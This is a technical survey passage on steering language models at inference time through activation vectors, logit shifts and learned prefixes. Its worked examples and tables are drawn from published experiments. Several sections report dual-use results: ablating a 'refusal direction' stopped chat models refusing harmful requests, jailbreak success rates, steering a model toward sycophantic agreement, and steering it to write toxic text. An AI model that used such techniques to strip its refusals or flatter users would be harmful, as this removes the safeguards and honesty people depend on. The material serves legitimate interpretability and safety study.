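# Steering a language model while it generates: changing activations, shifting output logits or adding a learned prefix

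## How a model produces a token, and the three places to intervene

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It does this using its weights, usually billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and ordinarily stay the same afterwards. A developer who wants the model to refuse dangerous requests more often, or to write more politely, can train the weights further. Alternatively, the developer can steer the model, which means changing its behaviour during use without changing its weights. Steering is easy to undo because the original behaviour returns as soon as the intervention stops.

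Papers define "steering" differently. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) uses the word only for changes to activations, the vectors that a model computes internally, and classes trained prefixes as a light form of fine-tuning. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies it to nearly every method, from written prompts to changes in the raw scores that a model gives each possible next token. The broader definition suits a comparison of methods, with ordinary written prompting as the baseline. *From Weights to Activations* traces steering in language processing to 2017, when researchers found a "sentiment neuron", a single unit that pushed generated text towards a chosen sentiment when they fixed its value.

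### From text to the next token

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens and replaces each with a number. Tokens can include spaces, so the same word can have more than one number. In one of OpenAI's examples, "time" is token 2435, but with a space in front it is token 640. An embedding table then turns each number into a vector. In Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, that vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers.

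The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds to it, in two steps that Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write in this form:

h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + Attn(h₁, …, hᵢ)

hᵢ′ = h̃ᵢ + MLP(h̃ᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the residual stream at position i on entry to a layer, and hᵢ′ is the same stream on exit. The attention step brings in information from earlier positions, while the MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately. Both steps add their output to the residual stream, so a vector inserted at a middle layer is still part of the sum after the final layer, unless later layers add something that cancels it.

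For the attention step, the model multiplies the residual stream by three weight matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value at each position. It compares the query at the current position with the key at every position j up to and including its own. Each comparison yields a weight aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d), where d is the length of the key vectors. The output is the weighted average of the values:

o = Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ

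No position can attend to later ones, so the keys and values of earlier tokens do not change when new tokens arrive. Software stores them in a key-value cache and computes only the newest position at each step. Generation has two stages. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass and fills the cache. During decoding, it produces one token at a time and adds each token's keys and values to the cache.

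After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the residual stream at the newest position into one logit z(v), a raw score, for each token v in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σᵤ exp(z(u))

The program draws the next token at random from P or, under greedy decoding, takes the token with the highest score. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the cycle, starting from the new token's embedding.

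To see what changing the logits does, suppose a model is about to answer a questionable request and only three opening tokens are possible. Someone adds 1 to the logit of "Sorry".

| Token | Logit | Probability | New logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 2 | 66.5% | 2 | 46.8% |
| Sorry | 1 | 24.5% | 2 | 46.8% |
| Here | 0 | 9.0% | 0 | 6.3% |

The addition multiplies the odds of "Sorry" against the other two tokens by e, about 2.72. The probabilities of "Sure" and "Here" shrink in proportion, so the ratio between them stays at 7.4 to 1. The change in a token's probability depends on its starting logit. If "Sorry" had started at −8, the same addition would have raised its probability from 0.004% to 0.011%, a change too small to notice. OpenAI ran into this when it tried to make the word "microwave" appear in recipes. Adding 1 to the token's logit, which multiplies its odds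 by about 2.7, often failed to produce the word. Adding 5 (a factor of about 148) worked, and adding 10 (about 22,000) produced it too often.

### Where each method acts

A learned prefix is a block of trained vectors placed before the text, either where token embeddings would go or among the layers' internal vectors, depending on the variant. The prefix is fixed before generation starts, but it affects every step because its keys and values stay in the cache. Each new query attends to them, and they add terms to both sums in the attention formula. Their attention weights depend on the query, so the same prefix can strongly affect one token and barely affect the next.

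An activation change happens inside the layers. In the simplest version, which *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) takes as its basic setting, the intervention adds a multiple of a steering vector v to the residual stream at a chosen layer and position:

h̃ = h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. Many methods repeat the addition at every generated token, but a single early change can have a lasting effect. A changed residual stream produces changed keys and values in the layers above, and these enter the cache just as a prefix does. Zhu and Zhu steered only the final token of a prompt that asked how to synthesise an opioid. The model opened with "Sorry" and kept refusing without further steering. Either the altered cache or the word "Sorry", now part of the text, could have sustained the refusal, and the experiments do not separate the two. V-Steer, the method in *Steering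 Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), is even more like a prefix. It rescales value vectors in the cache once, after prefill, and generation then runs as usual.

A logit shift acts after the last layer, between the unembedding and the softmax. A fixed logit bias adds the same number to a given token's logit at every step. A context-dependent logit shift recomputes the numbers from the text so far, usually with a second model or a second prompt. Neither changes the activations behind the current token, so both can influence later tokens only by changing which token is sampled. A prefix or an activation change also affects later tokens through the cache.

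### Access, training and cost

| Method | What changes | When it acts | Access needed | What needs training | Extra cost per generated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prefix | Vectors ahead of the text | Fixed before generation; acts at every step through the cache | Weights, for training; input embeddings or cache, for use | The prefix | Attention to more positions: about 0.4% for 100 of them |
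| Activation change | Residual stream or other internal vectors | During the pass, at chosen layers and tokens | Hidden states, to read and overwrite | Often nothing, if averages over examples supply the vector; some methods train it | One vector addition: about 0.00003%; none if only prompt tokens change |
| Fixed logit bias | Scores of listed tokens | Every step, by the same amount | An API setting, where the provider offers one | Nothing | Close to none |
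| Context-dependent logit shift | Scores, by amounts that vary with the text | Every step | Logits at every step | Often a second model; nothing if a second prompt supplies the contrast | Usually another pass through a model |

The percentages for prefixes and activation changes come from *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), which counts arithmetic operations for Llama 2 7B. Generating one token takes that model about 13 billion operations, and adding a ready-scaled steering vector takes 4,096 more. The prefix figure is for 100 extra tokens of written prompt, but it should also apply to a trained prefix, because attention processes a cached trained vector like any other position. By the same formulas, putting 100 extra tokens in front of a 20-token request makes the initial pass (prefill) take about six times as many operations, although an operator who reuses one prefix can compute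 its cache once and keep it.

On real hardware, plain activation steering adds almost no time per token. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B took 60.88 milliseconds per token without steering. That baseline and three steering methods differed by at most 0.67 milliseconds, about 1%, and one steered run was faster than the baseline, so the differences are noise. More elaborate methods do need extra time or computation. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that measures how widely attention spreads at each step and uses the result to rescale one layer's contribution to the residual stream. It kept 94.3% of the undefended model's speed. Two defences that compare the model's output under two different prompts ran slower, as expected, since they need a second stream of computation. *Beyond Steering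 Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed vector with a trained function that moves each activation in several steps, so it requires training and more computation per token.

For many users, the choice depends first on their access to the model. Training a prefix requires gradients through the whole model, and, as An and colleagues point out, the prefix works only with the model it was trained on. Using the prefix requires feeding in vectors, which a text-only interface doesn't allow. Changing activations requires software that can overwrite hidden states during the computation. In practice, both methods are available only to people who run the model themselves.

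A fixed logit bias is the exception. OpenAI lets customers set a value from −100 to 100 for each token on supported models, and its server adds that value to the token's logit before sampling. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference, support varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In July 2025, Microsoft listed both logit bias and token probabilities as unsupported for the reasoning models on its Azure service. Customers without these features can neither shift the logits nor see them, so they can steer the model only through the written prompt.

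### Measures of success and damage

Much of the evidence on steering comes from jailbreaks, prompts that attackers write to get round a model's refusals. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that get the result the attacker wants, such as a harmful answer, and it depends heavily on how one counts attempts. For the SeqBreak attack on the open model Vicuna, with one of the tested defences in place, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives a rate of 35% for a single count and 97% for the maximum number of queries.

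The defence success rate is the share of attack attempts that the model resists. Dang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge whether each response blocked the harmful aim. The defence and attack success rates add up to 100% when both are measured with the same prompts, judge and counting method. Different papers rarely share all three, so subtracting one paper's attack success rate from 100% usually doesn't give a figure comparable with another paper's defence success rate.

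A model that refuses everything has a perfect defence success rate, so testers also need to report the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model wrongly declines. They measure it on harmless requests that look dangerous, such as the 250 prompts of the XSTest collection. Dang and colleagues count any response without a substantive answer as an over-refusal, including incoherent ones. Their full method resisted 97% of attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and over-refused 1.4% of harmless requests. Without the step that accumulates the warning signal over successive tokens, it still resisted 94% of attacks but over-refused 83% of harmless requests.

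Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens it is

exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(xᵢ | earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 10 means that the scoring model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing evenly among ten tokens. Perplexity is a rough measure of fluency, with lower values usually treated as more fluent. Repeating a sentence over and over lowers perplexity because the text becomes predictable, while an unusual but well-written sentence can raise it. Text in a rare style will also have higher perplexity, even when the steering worked as intended.

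Many researchers therefore ask a judge model to grade fluency directly. In AxBench, a widely used test of steering towards a concept, the judge grades whether a response expresses the concept, follows the user's instruction and reads fluently. AxBench combines the three grades in a harmonic mean, which one very low grade pulls down sharply, so a response that is stuffed with the concept but otherwise useless scores low. Judge models make errors and have preferences of their own, and scores from different judges can't be compared directly, just as attack rates from different papers can't.

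The methods have no common unit of strength. Strength depends on the multiplier α for a steering vector, on the size of the bias relative to the token scores for a logit bias, and on length and what was learned in training for a prefix. The methods therefore have to be compared by their outputs, and the target behaviour must change while the quality of the model's ordinary work stays above some floor. For each length of intervention, Zhu and Zhu tried four strengths and kept the one that gave the most control over the behaviour while preserving at least 80% of the unsteered score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. That floor is lenient for a product whose users would notice the loss of a fifth of its test score. A stricter floor would favour weaker interventions and could change how the methods rank.

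The choice of task can also change whether steering beats prompting. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models choose correctly between calling a software tool, asking for missing details and declining. On Qwen3-8B, a steering vector scored 42.0% on the initial decision and a written prompt scored 40.5%. On the follow-up turn, steering scored 16.3% and prompting 24.5%, so a test that ended after the first turn would have put steering ahead.

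## Changing activations: how a steering vector is built and applied

Researchers usually build a steering vector by running the model on texts that show some behaviour and on similar texts that don't, and recording the activations at one layer. They then subtract the average for the texts without the behaviour from the average for those with it. The difference is the steering vector, a direction in activation space. Adding it to the model's activations during generation should strengthen the behaviour, and subtracting it should weaken it.

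### The standard recipe

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, gave this recipe its usual form, contrastive activation addition (CAA). They built vectors for seven behaviours, among them refusal, corrigibility (accepting correction or change) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each example is a question with two possible answers, A and B. Appending the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour makes the positive text, and appending the other letter makes the negative text. The model processes both, and the researchers record the residual stream at the answer letter. For N pairs, the steering vector is the mean difference:

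v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Both texts in a pair contain the same question, so subtracting their activations cancels most of the information about its subject. The effect of the answer letters also cancels across pairs, as long as the answer showing the behaviour is labelled A about as often as B.

Suppose that activations had only two entries, x and y, and that three pairs gave these values:

| Pair | With the behaviour | Without it | Difference |
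|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1) | (1, 0) | (3, 1) |
| 2 | (3, 5) | (1, 3) | (2, 2) |
| 3 | (6, 3) | (2, 3) | (4, 0) |
| Mean | | | (3, 1) |

The steering vector is v = (3, 1). When a new request produces the activation h = (1, 4), the program replaces that activation with h + αv, which is (4, 5) at steering strength α = 1. Suppose the vector steers towards refusal and the later layers compute the log-odds of refusing as 0.3x + 0.4y − 3 for an activation (x, y), although real layers do not compute a plain weighted sum. Steering then raises the log-odds from −1.1 to 0.2 and the probability of a refusal from 25% to 55%.

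CAA makes this addition at every token position after the user's prompt. Panickssery and colleagues tested every layer and found the strongest effects at layer 13 and its neighbours in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion version. When they steered the larger model at layer 13 with strengths of −1, 0 and +1, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.45, 0.57 and 0.83, and that of the refusing answer was 0.56, 0.78 and 0.86. The probability of the sycophantic answer changed little (0.56, 0.63 and 0.60), and adding the vector slightly lowered it instead of raising it. The effect on sycophancy was clearer in the smaller model's answers to open-ended questions. When told that people should eat only dessert, the model called this a great idea with twice the sycophancy vector added, and declined to recommend the diet with twice the vector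 subtracted. Computing a vector took under five minutes on one graphics processor.

An earlier version of the method used only one pair of texts. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2-XL on the word "weddings" and on a blank space, and took the difference between the activations entering layer 16. They then added this vector at the start of 500 web documents and compared the probability of each token with and without it. On average, the probability of "bride" rose about fivefold, that of "wedding" 2.8-fold and that of "married" 2.4-fold. The probabilities of "OG" and "08", which have no visible connection to marriage, also at least doubled. The largest fall was about 30%, for "Image". The effect was fairly specific, since perplexity dropped by 12.5% on sentences about weddings and hardly changed on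 other sentences. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence lowered perplexity by a similar amount on the wedding sentences but raised it by 13% on the others.

### Other ways to find the direction

The difference of means is the simplest estimate of a direction, but several other methods use the same recorded activations. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the line along which the activations vary most. If it is applied to all the activations together, it may pick up a difference in topic when topic varies more than the behaviour does. Linear artificial tomography (LAT) reduces this problem by applying PCA to the differences within pairs. A linear probe is a small classifier trained to distinguish positive activations from negative ones, and its weights serve as the steering vector.

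A sparse autoencoder needs more preparation because it is a separate network that must first be trained. It rebuilds each activation from a small number of features in a large dictionary, and each feature has its own direction. The researcher looks for a feature that is active mainly in the positive examples and steers along its direction.

Inference-time intervention (ITI) changes a different place. A model's attention step consists of many heads, which run in parallel with their own queries, keys and values. ITI trains a probe on the output of every head, keeps the heads whose probes classify best, and shifts only those. For a chosen head with output a, the shift is

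a′ = a + ασ v/‖v‖

where v is the difference of means for that head and σ is the standard deviation of its outputs along v. Scaling by σ gives heads with widely varying outputs a larger push.

Cai and colleagues compared these methods on five formatting rules: write in lowercase, use one sentence, use no commas, end with a question, and end with the exact words "Hope this helps!" They built the vectors from 100 questions with and without the written rule, then tested them on 200 other questions without it. A response counted only if it followed the rule and still answered the question.

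| Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Difference of means (CAA) | 38.0% | 26.4% | 33.4% |
| PCA | 38.2% | 26.0% | 33.1% |
| PCA of paired differences (LAT) | 38.0% | 25.9% | 34.0% |
| Linear probe | 39.3% | 28.0% | 30.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | – | – | 19.2% |
| Selected attention heads (ITI) | 3.2% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Rule written in the prompt | 95.6% | 90.9% | 89.9% |

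The four methods that use a single dense direction in the residual stream score within four points of one another on every model, so the choice among them hardly matters for these tasks. Their scores are somewhat inflated, because the experimenters chose each layer and strength using the same 200 questions that produced the reported scores.

ITI does better on truthfulness, which its inventors designed it to improve. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) reports that ITI raised Llama-3-8B's share of truthful answers from 47% to 59%, although its share of informative answers fell from 97% to 90%. ITI did not change truthfulness on the smaller Gemma-2-2B.

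### Removing, rotating and adding on a condition

Adding αv moves every activation by the same amount. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that CAA doesn't account for how much of the behaviour the model already shows, so the same strength can be too much for one prompt and too little for another.

Directional ablation deletes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction. With v̂ for the steering vector scaled to length 1,

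h′ = h − (h·v̂)v̂

In the two-dimensional example, h = (1, 4) becomes (−1.1, 3.3), which is at right angles to v, and the probability of a refusal drops from 25% to 12%. This operation has no strength setting to choose. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) applied it to a difference-of-means vector at all layers and token positions, and chat models stopped refusing many harmful requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) complicated the claim of a single direction by finding that different types of refusal have different directions. Those directions share a large component, however, and removing a direction built from 11 types together suppressed refusal broadly.

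Steering can remove part of an activation and add something else in its place. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) changed the tense of generated sentences by adding the direction for the new tense. Also subtracting a full copy of the old tense's direction usually made the results worse, but removing only the activation's existing component along that direction avoided most of the harm.

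Another option is activation capping, from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which uses a direction v̂ that separates a model's default assistant character from other characters it can play. If the projection h·v̂ is below a threshold τ, the method raises it to τ; otherwise it leaves the activation unchanged. The paper sets τ at the 25th percentile of projections across a large sample of responses. In its experiments, capping has to be applied to several layers at once to have a useful effect. The threshold depends on the text used to calibrate it. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds set in English do not transfer to other languages.

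In the example, addition increased the length of h from 4.1 to 6.4. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) keeps the length fixed by rotating the activation within a plane that contains the behaviour's direction. One variant rotates only activations that already point partly towards the behaviour.

Conditional activation steering (CAST) steers the model only when the prompt meets a condition. It uses a behaviour vector, such as one for refusal, and a condition vector, such as one for a forbidden subject. If the cosine similarity between the prompt's activation and the condition vector passes a threshold, the program adds the behaviour vector to the model's activations. According to *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), the check happens once, while the model processes the prompt, and a match turns on steering for every generated token. CAST would therefore miss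 a forbidden subject that first comes up partway through the answer.

### Choosing the strength

The effect of a given steering strength α depends on the length of the activations. For their tense vectors, Klerings and colleagues needed strengths of 5 to 25 in Llama-3.1-8B but 100 to 250 in Qwen-2.5-7B, whose activations are generally longer. The best strength also rose with depth, as activation length does. Many researchers therefore state the strength as a fraction of the typical activation length. In Cai and colleagues' comparison, the best settings for the formatting rules added a vector 0.5 to 1.5 times as long as the activation. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) also reports that steering often needs a vector at least about as long as the activation.

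For small strengths, calculus gives a good account of the effect. Take any smooth score g that the later layers compute from the activation, such as the log-odds of refusing. Its Jacobian J lists how fast the score changes as each entry of the activation changes. An appendix by Cai and colleagues splits the effect of steering into a linear part and a remainder r:

g(h + αv) − g(h) = αJv + r, with |r| ≤ ½Mα²‖v‖²

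M is an upper limit on the score's curvature, or how quickly its slopes change, between h and h + αv. In the example J = (0.3, 0.4), so each unit of α adds 0.3 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.3 to the log-odds. The formula is exact at any strength for a weighted sum, which has no curvature. When the score does curve, doubling α doubles the linear part and quadruples the limit on the error. The linear part is guaranteed to exceed the error only while α is below 2|Jv| / (M‖v‖²). Beyond that point, the bound no longer guarantees that the score moves in the intended direction.

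Nobody knows M in advance for a large model, and a vector as long as the activation may not be a small change. Skifstad and colleagues measured how much the slopes vary from text to text by comparing 50 Jacobians per layer in Gemma-2-2B on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Early and late layers scored up to about 0.8 even for unrelated prompts, but the middle layers scored only around 0.5 for prompts on the same subject. The linear account fits least well in these middle layers, where steering usually works best. Their method partly corrects for this by feedback. At each layer it measures how far h·v̂ is from a target value and scales the push to the remaining gap, so errors from earlier layers do not simply build up.

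The same calculus gives a best direction. Let s_g be the gradient of the target score, the direction in which it rises fastest. Moving one unit along s_g gains ‖s_g‖, and no other direction gains more. Usually the developer also wants to leave some measure of task quality alone. If s_u is its gradient, the best direction that does not change quality to first order is s_g with its component along s_u taken out:

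v* = Ps_g / ‖Ps_g‖, where P = I − s_u s_uᵀ / ‖s_u‖²

The gain per unit is then ‖s_g‖ |sin θ|, where θ is the angle between the two gradients. Protecting quality barely reduces the gain when the gradients are nearly perpendicular, but removes almost all of it when they are nearly parallel, because whatever raises the behaviour then also changes the quality of the work.

Suppose that task quality in the example depends only on y. The best unrestricted direction, (0.6, 0.8), adds 0.5 to the log-odds of refusal per unit of length. The best direction that leaves task quality unchanged, (1, 0), adds 0.3. The difference-of-means vector adds 0.41 but also changes y, because it is built without using either gradient. The theorem applies only to one position in one text. Both gradients may change direction at the next token, so a fixed vector may not be the best choice throughout a response.

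### Why a large dose breaks the text

Before the unembedding, a transformer normalises the residual stream, which removes most information about its length but keeps its direction. When αv is much longer than h, the sum h + αv points in almost the same direction as v. With α = 100, the example's activation (1, 4) becomes (301, 104), and an activation of (5, −2) from an unrelated prompt becomes (305, 98). Both point in nearly the same direction, so the model would predict nearly the same next-token probabilities for both prompts.

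Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that, as α grows, the logits of a transformer steered at every position approach those that the unembedding assigns to the normalised steering vector, regardless of the prompt. At a strength of 200, the most likely next tokens under a "joy" vector included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", regardless of what would fit the sentence. For some concepts and layers, the most likely token became a dash or a full stop.

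They also analyzed intermediate values of α in a simplified model where each concept is a separate set of tokens. As α increases, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. Tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than those inside it, so there is a middle range of α where the concept is strong and word choice is still varied. Near zero, cross-entropy (the average surprise from which perplexity is calculated) grows with α², while the steering effect grows in proportion to α. A very small α therefore raises cross-entropy very little compared with its effect. Tests on eleven language models showed the same rise and fall in token probabilities and the same U-shaped cross-entropy curve around zero.

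Text usually degrades well before the limit. One explanation is that later layers learned to process only the activations that occur in ordinary use, and a large push produces vectors outside that range. *Why Steering Works* (2026) bases its model of lost ability on this assumption. The generative meta-model, a diffusion model trained on ordinary activations, provides some support for it. When it moved steered activations back towards the normal range, the text became more fluent at the same concept strength.

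*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) describes how repeated steering can accumulate over tokens, moving activations further from their normal length or direction until the text starts to repeat itself. Klerings and colleagues found that timing mattered when Llama had to copy "It is snowing." Steering towards the past tense only immediately before the verb produced "It was snowing." Applying the same vector at every step produced a sentence that began "It was a day". In open-ended writing, a change of tense often came with a change of topic.

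The number of steered positions may also explain why Turner and colleagues could add such large vectors. Their anger vector worked at nearly ten times the length of the activations it modified, and GPT-2-XL still wrote coherent sentences. They added it only at the first few positions of the prompt, so it affected each new token only through attention.

### Directions that classify but do not control

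A probe can detect a behaviour in a model's activations even when pushing the activations along the probe's direction doesn't produce that behaviour. Cai and colleagues found this when they tested five formatting rules on Qwen3-8B. For each rule, probes on more than half of the model's 1,152 attention heads classified all 40 validation examples correctly. For the rule about ending with "Hope this helps!", probes on 650 heads had perfect scores, yet shifting the 48 heads that ITI selected never produced the ending.

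Part of the problem is how the heads were selected. Because 650 heads tied for first place, a tie-breaking rule picked the 48, and the scores didn't separate the heads that matter from the rest. The classification task was also too easy, because only the positive examples contained a written instruction and a probe could succeed by detecting the extra wording. But a poor choice of heads cannot be the whole explanation, because every other internal method also scored 0% on this rule, on all three models. Adding a vector equally at every token may be a poor way to produce one exact sentence at one particular moment.

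The linear formula shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose that texts with and without a behaviour differed only along the direction (4, −3). A probe could separate them without error, but adding (4, −3) to the example's activation would change the log-odds of refusal by 0.3 × 4 − 0.4 × 3 = 0. Steering works only if the later layers respond to the difference that the probe detects. Consistent with this, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found across 24 pairs of contrasting concepts that steering had more effect where the concept's direction aligned with the model's output projection. Where it did not align, steering could have no effect even when the concept was present in the activations.

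The gap between detecting a property and controlling it also appears outside formatting. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested three models by removing directions associated with giving in to pressure. Removing the directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 changed no behaviour, although even the weaker one was statistically significant. Only removing the direction with a score of 0.778 had an effect, cutting the rate at which the model switched its answer by 4.8 percentage points. Higher probe scores went with better control in that experiment, but the perfect scores on the formatting rules show that a high score does not guarantee control. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) tried 29 configurations on errors in medical reasoning and attributes their failure to entanglement between the directions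 that revealed an error and those the model needed to do the task.

One remedy is to account for a direction's effect on later layers when searching for it. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) first identified the directions with the most influence on later activations, then trained probes that could use only those directions. Median classification accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but steering improved substantially, most of all in the early and middle layers. Ordinary probes had gained some of their accuracy from directions with little influence on the model's later computation.

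## Shifting the output logits: fixed biases, classifiers and paired models

A steering vector can fail because later layers do not respond to it. A logit shift avoids this problem because it acts after the last layer. The hard part is choosing how far to shift each token's logit, since the same word can support the target behaviour in one sentence and work against it in another. Logit methods differ mainly in how much of the text they use to choose the shift.

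### A fixed bias

A fixed logit bias stays the same whatever the text says, so it works well for a token that is wrong wherever it appears. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) banned the tokens "pass" and "..." from a model's answers to programming tests by setting their logits to −∞. Both are valid Python placeholders for unwritten code, so the model could otherwise have used them to leave a function empty. They also banned "</", but only as the first token of certain answers, where it would have closed the code block immediately. That ban depends on position, so it goes slightly beyond a fixed bias.

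Few words are inappropriate in every context. An and colleagues ranked tokens by how strongly they indicate toxicity in a labelled collection of text. Obscenities fill much of the list, but the top token is "you", and "I", "her", "black" and "woman" are also in the first 50. A fixed penalty on the whole list would make it hard for a model to address its user or write about women. Penalising only the obscenities would not prevent insults made of ordinary words.

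### SWAI: token statistics with a candidate filter

An and colleagues built their ranking for SWAI (Statistical Writing style Aligned Inference), which adds a simple check against context. SWAI needs a collection of texts sorted into classes, such as elementary, intermediate and advanced English. For the target class, let c(v) be the number of times token v occurs and N the total number of tokens. Let c̄(v) and N̄ be the same counts for all the other classes together. The raw score compares the odds of the token in the two groups:

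s(v) = log [(c(v) + a(v)) / (N + A − c(v) − a(v))] − log [(c̄(v) + a(v)) / (N̄ + A − c̄(v) − a(v))]

The smoothing term a(v) is 1% of the token's total count, with a minimum of 0.01, and A is the sum of these terms over the vocabulary. SWAI then divides the raw score by its estimated standard error:

q(v) = s(v) / √(1/(c(v) + a(v)) + 1/(c̄(v) + a(v)))

The division keeps rare words from scoring high by chance. Suppose the elementary texts contain 100,000 tokens and the others 200,000. A word that occurs 90 times in the elementary texts and 60 times in the others has a raw score of 1.08, and so does a word with counts of 3 and 2. After the division, the more frequent word scores 6.5 and the rarer one 1.2.

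SWAI computes this table once, before generation. At each step it takes the K tokens with the highest logits, ranks them by q(v) and adds a constant bonus δ to the top half, which gives the new logits z′:

z′(v) = z(v) + δ if v is in the favoured half, and z′(v) = z(v) otherwise

The standard settings are K = 100 and δ = 1.5, which multiplies a favoured token's odds by about 4.5. For one example step, suppose the target is advanced English, the text so far is "The new law will affect", and K is only 4. The logits below are invented, but the second column comes from the published score lists.

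| Token | In the top 50 for advanced text? | Logit | Probability | New logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| people | No | 3 | 64.3% | 3 | 30.2% |
| those | Yes (3.24) | 2 | 23.7% | 3.5 | 49.8% |
| individuals | Yes (3.36) | 1 | 8.7% | 2.5 | 18.3% |
| money | No | 0 | 3.2% | 0 | 1.5% |
| tackle | Yes (2.84) | −3 | 0.2% | −3 | 0.1% |

"Tackle" is typical of advanced text but makes no sense after "affect", so it falls outside the four candidates and gets no bonus. Without the filter, every advanced-sounding token in the vocabulary would get a bonus at every step, including the thousands that do not fit the sentence.

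The text determines which tokens become candidates but doesn't affect their scores, so "black" has the same toxicity score in an insult as in a description of a coat. The bonus always goes to half of the candidates, even when few are typical of the target. In the politeness experiments, only 63% to 71% of favoured tokens had positive scores, and most of the rest were missing from the table and counted as zero.

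### How well SWAI worked

An and colleagues asked models to rewrite news articles at one of three reading levels, and to rewrite online requests so that they sounded polite, neutral or impolite. GPT-4o then labelled each result. Accuracy is the share of texts whose label matched the target, so random guessing would score about 33%. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Reading level: accuracy | Reading level: perplexity | Politeness: accuracy | Politeness: perplexity |
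|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.11% | 11.99 | 56.70% | 18.58 |
| GeDi | 38.96% | 11.88 | 22.08% | 51.97 |
| DExperts | 35.06% | 13.12 | 68.83% | 15.62 |
| SWAI | 84.53% | 8.88 | 77.20% | 25.92 |

GeDi and DExperts are older logit methods that use additional trained models. The comparison included no activation method, so it doesn't show whether SWAI is better than a steering vector. The prompting baseline was also weak. The models tested were base models, not trained to follow instructions, and the written prompt did little better than chance on reading level. A chat model would probably follow the same prompt much more often, which would narrow SWAI's lead.

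SWAI's lead on reading level is still too large to be noise, and other checks support it. With Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash as a second judge, accuracy was 85.19%. Three human annotators recognised the intended level in 78% of elementary texts, 63% of intermediate texts and 73% of advanced ones. The method depended on the score table. When the researchers shuffled its scores among the tokens, accuracy fell by 28 to 46 points. When they used the advanced table to write elementary text, accuracy on that level fell from 91.7% to 9.5%. The bonus also needed tuning. Accuracy was 64.67% at δ = 1.0, peaked at δ = 1.5 and fell at higher values. The researchers ran this sweep on the reading-level task itself, so the headline figure is the best of four settings.

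The politeness result is less clear. SWAI was more accurate than prompting but raised perplexity by about 40%, while DExperts lowered perplexity. SWAI's eight-point lead in accuracy over DExperts could be chance, because DExperts' reported accuracies are all multiples of 1/77 and so probably come from only 77 texts.

In the toxicity test, SWAI produced toxic text for 38.46% of the toxic targets (its recall), against 0.5% for prompting. SWAI's accuracy was 78.33% and prompting's 50.25%, but these are not directly comparable because, combined with the reported precision and recall, they imply that about 35% of SWAI's targets were toxic, compared with 50% of prompting's. A model that never wrote anything toxic would have 65% accuracy on SWAI's mix of targets, and SWAI would have about 69% on an even mix. DExperts had a higher recall, 58.28%, but its figures seem to be averages over both classes,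 so its lead may come from a different way of counting. Getting a base model to write toxic text is also a different task from protecting a chat model against attackers.

### Class probabilities: GeDi and FUDGE

A context-dependent shift can raise a token's logit in one sentence and lower it in another. One way to compute the shift is to estimate the probability that the text would belong to the target class if that token came next.

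Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, did this with a small language model trained on labelled text. The label, such as "positive" or "negative", stands in front of each training example. During generation, the small model computes how probable the text is under the wanted label c and under the opposite label c̄. Write x for the text so far, and t for its length once v is included. Bayes' rule then gives the class probability:

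P(c | x, v) = P(c) P(x, v | c)^(k/t) / [P(c) P(x, v | c)^(k/t) + P(c̄) P(x, v | c̄)^(k/t)]

The constant k is learned in training, and dividing by t stops the evidence from piling up as the text gets longer. GeDi multiplies the main model's probability for v by a power of this result:

P′(v) ∝ P(v) · P(c | x, v)^ω

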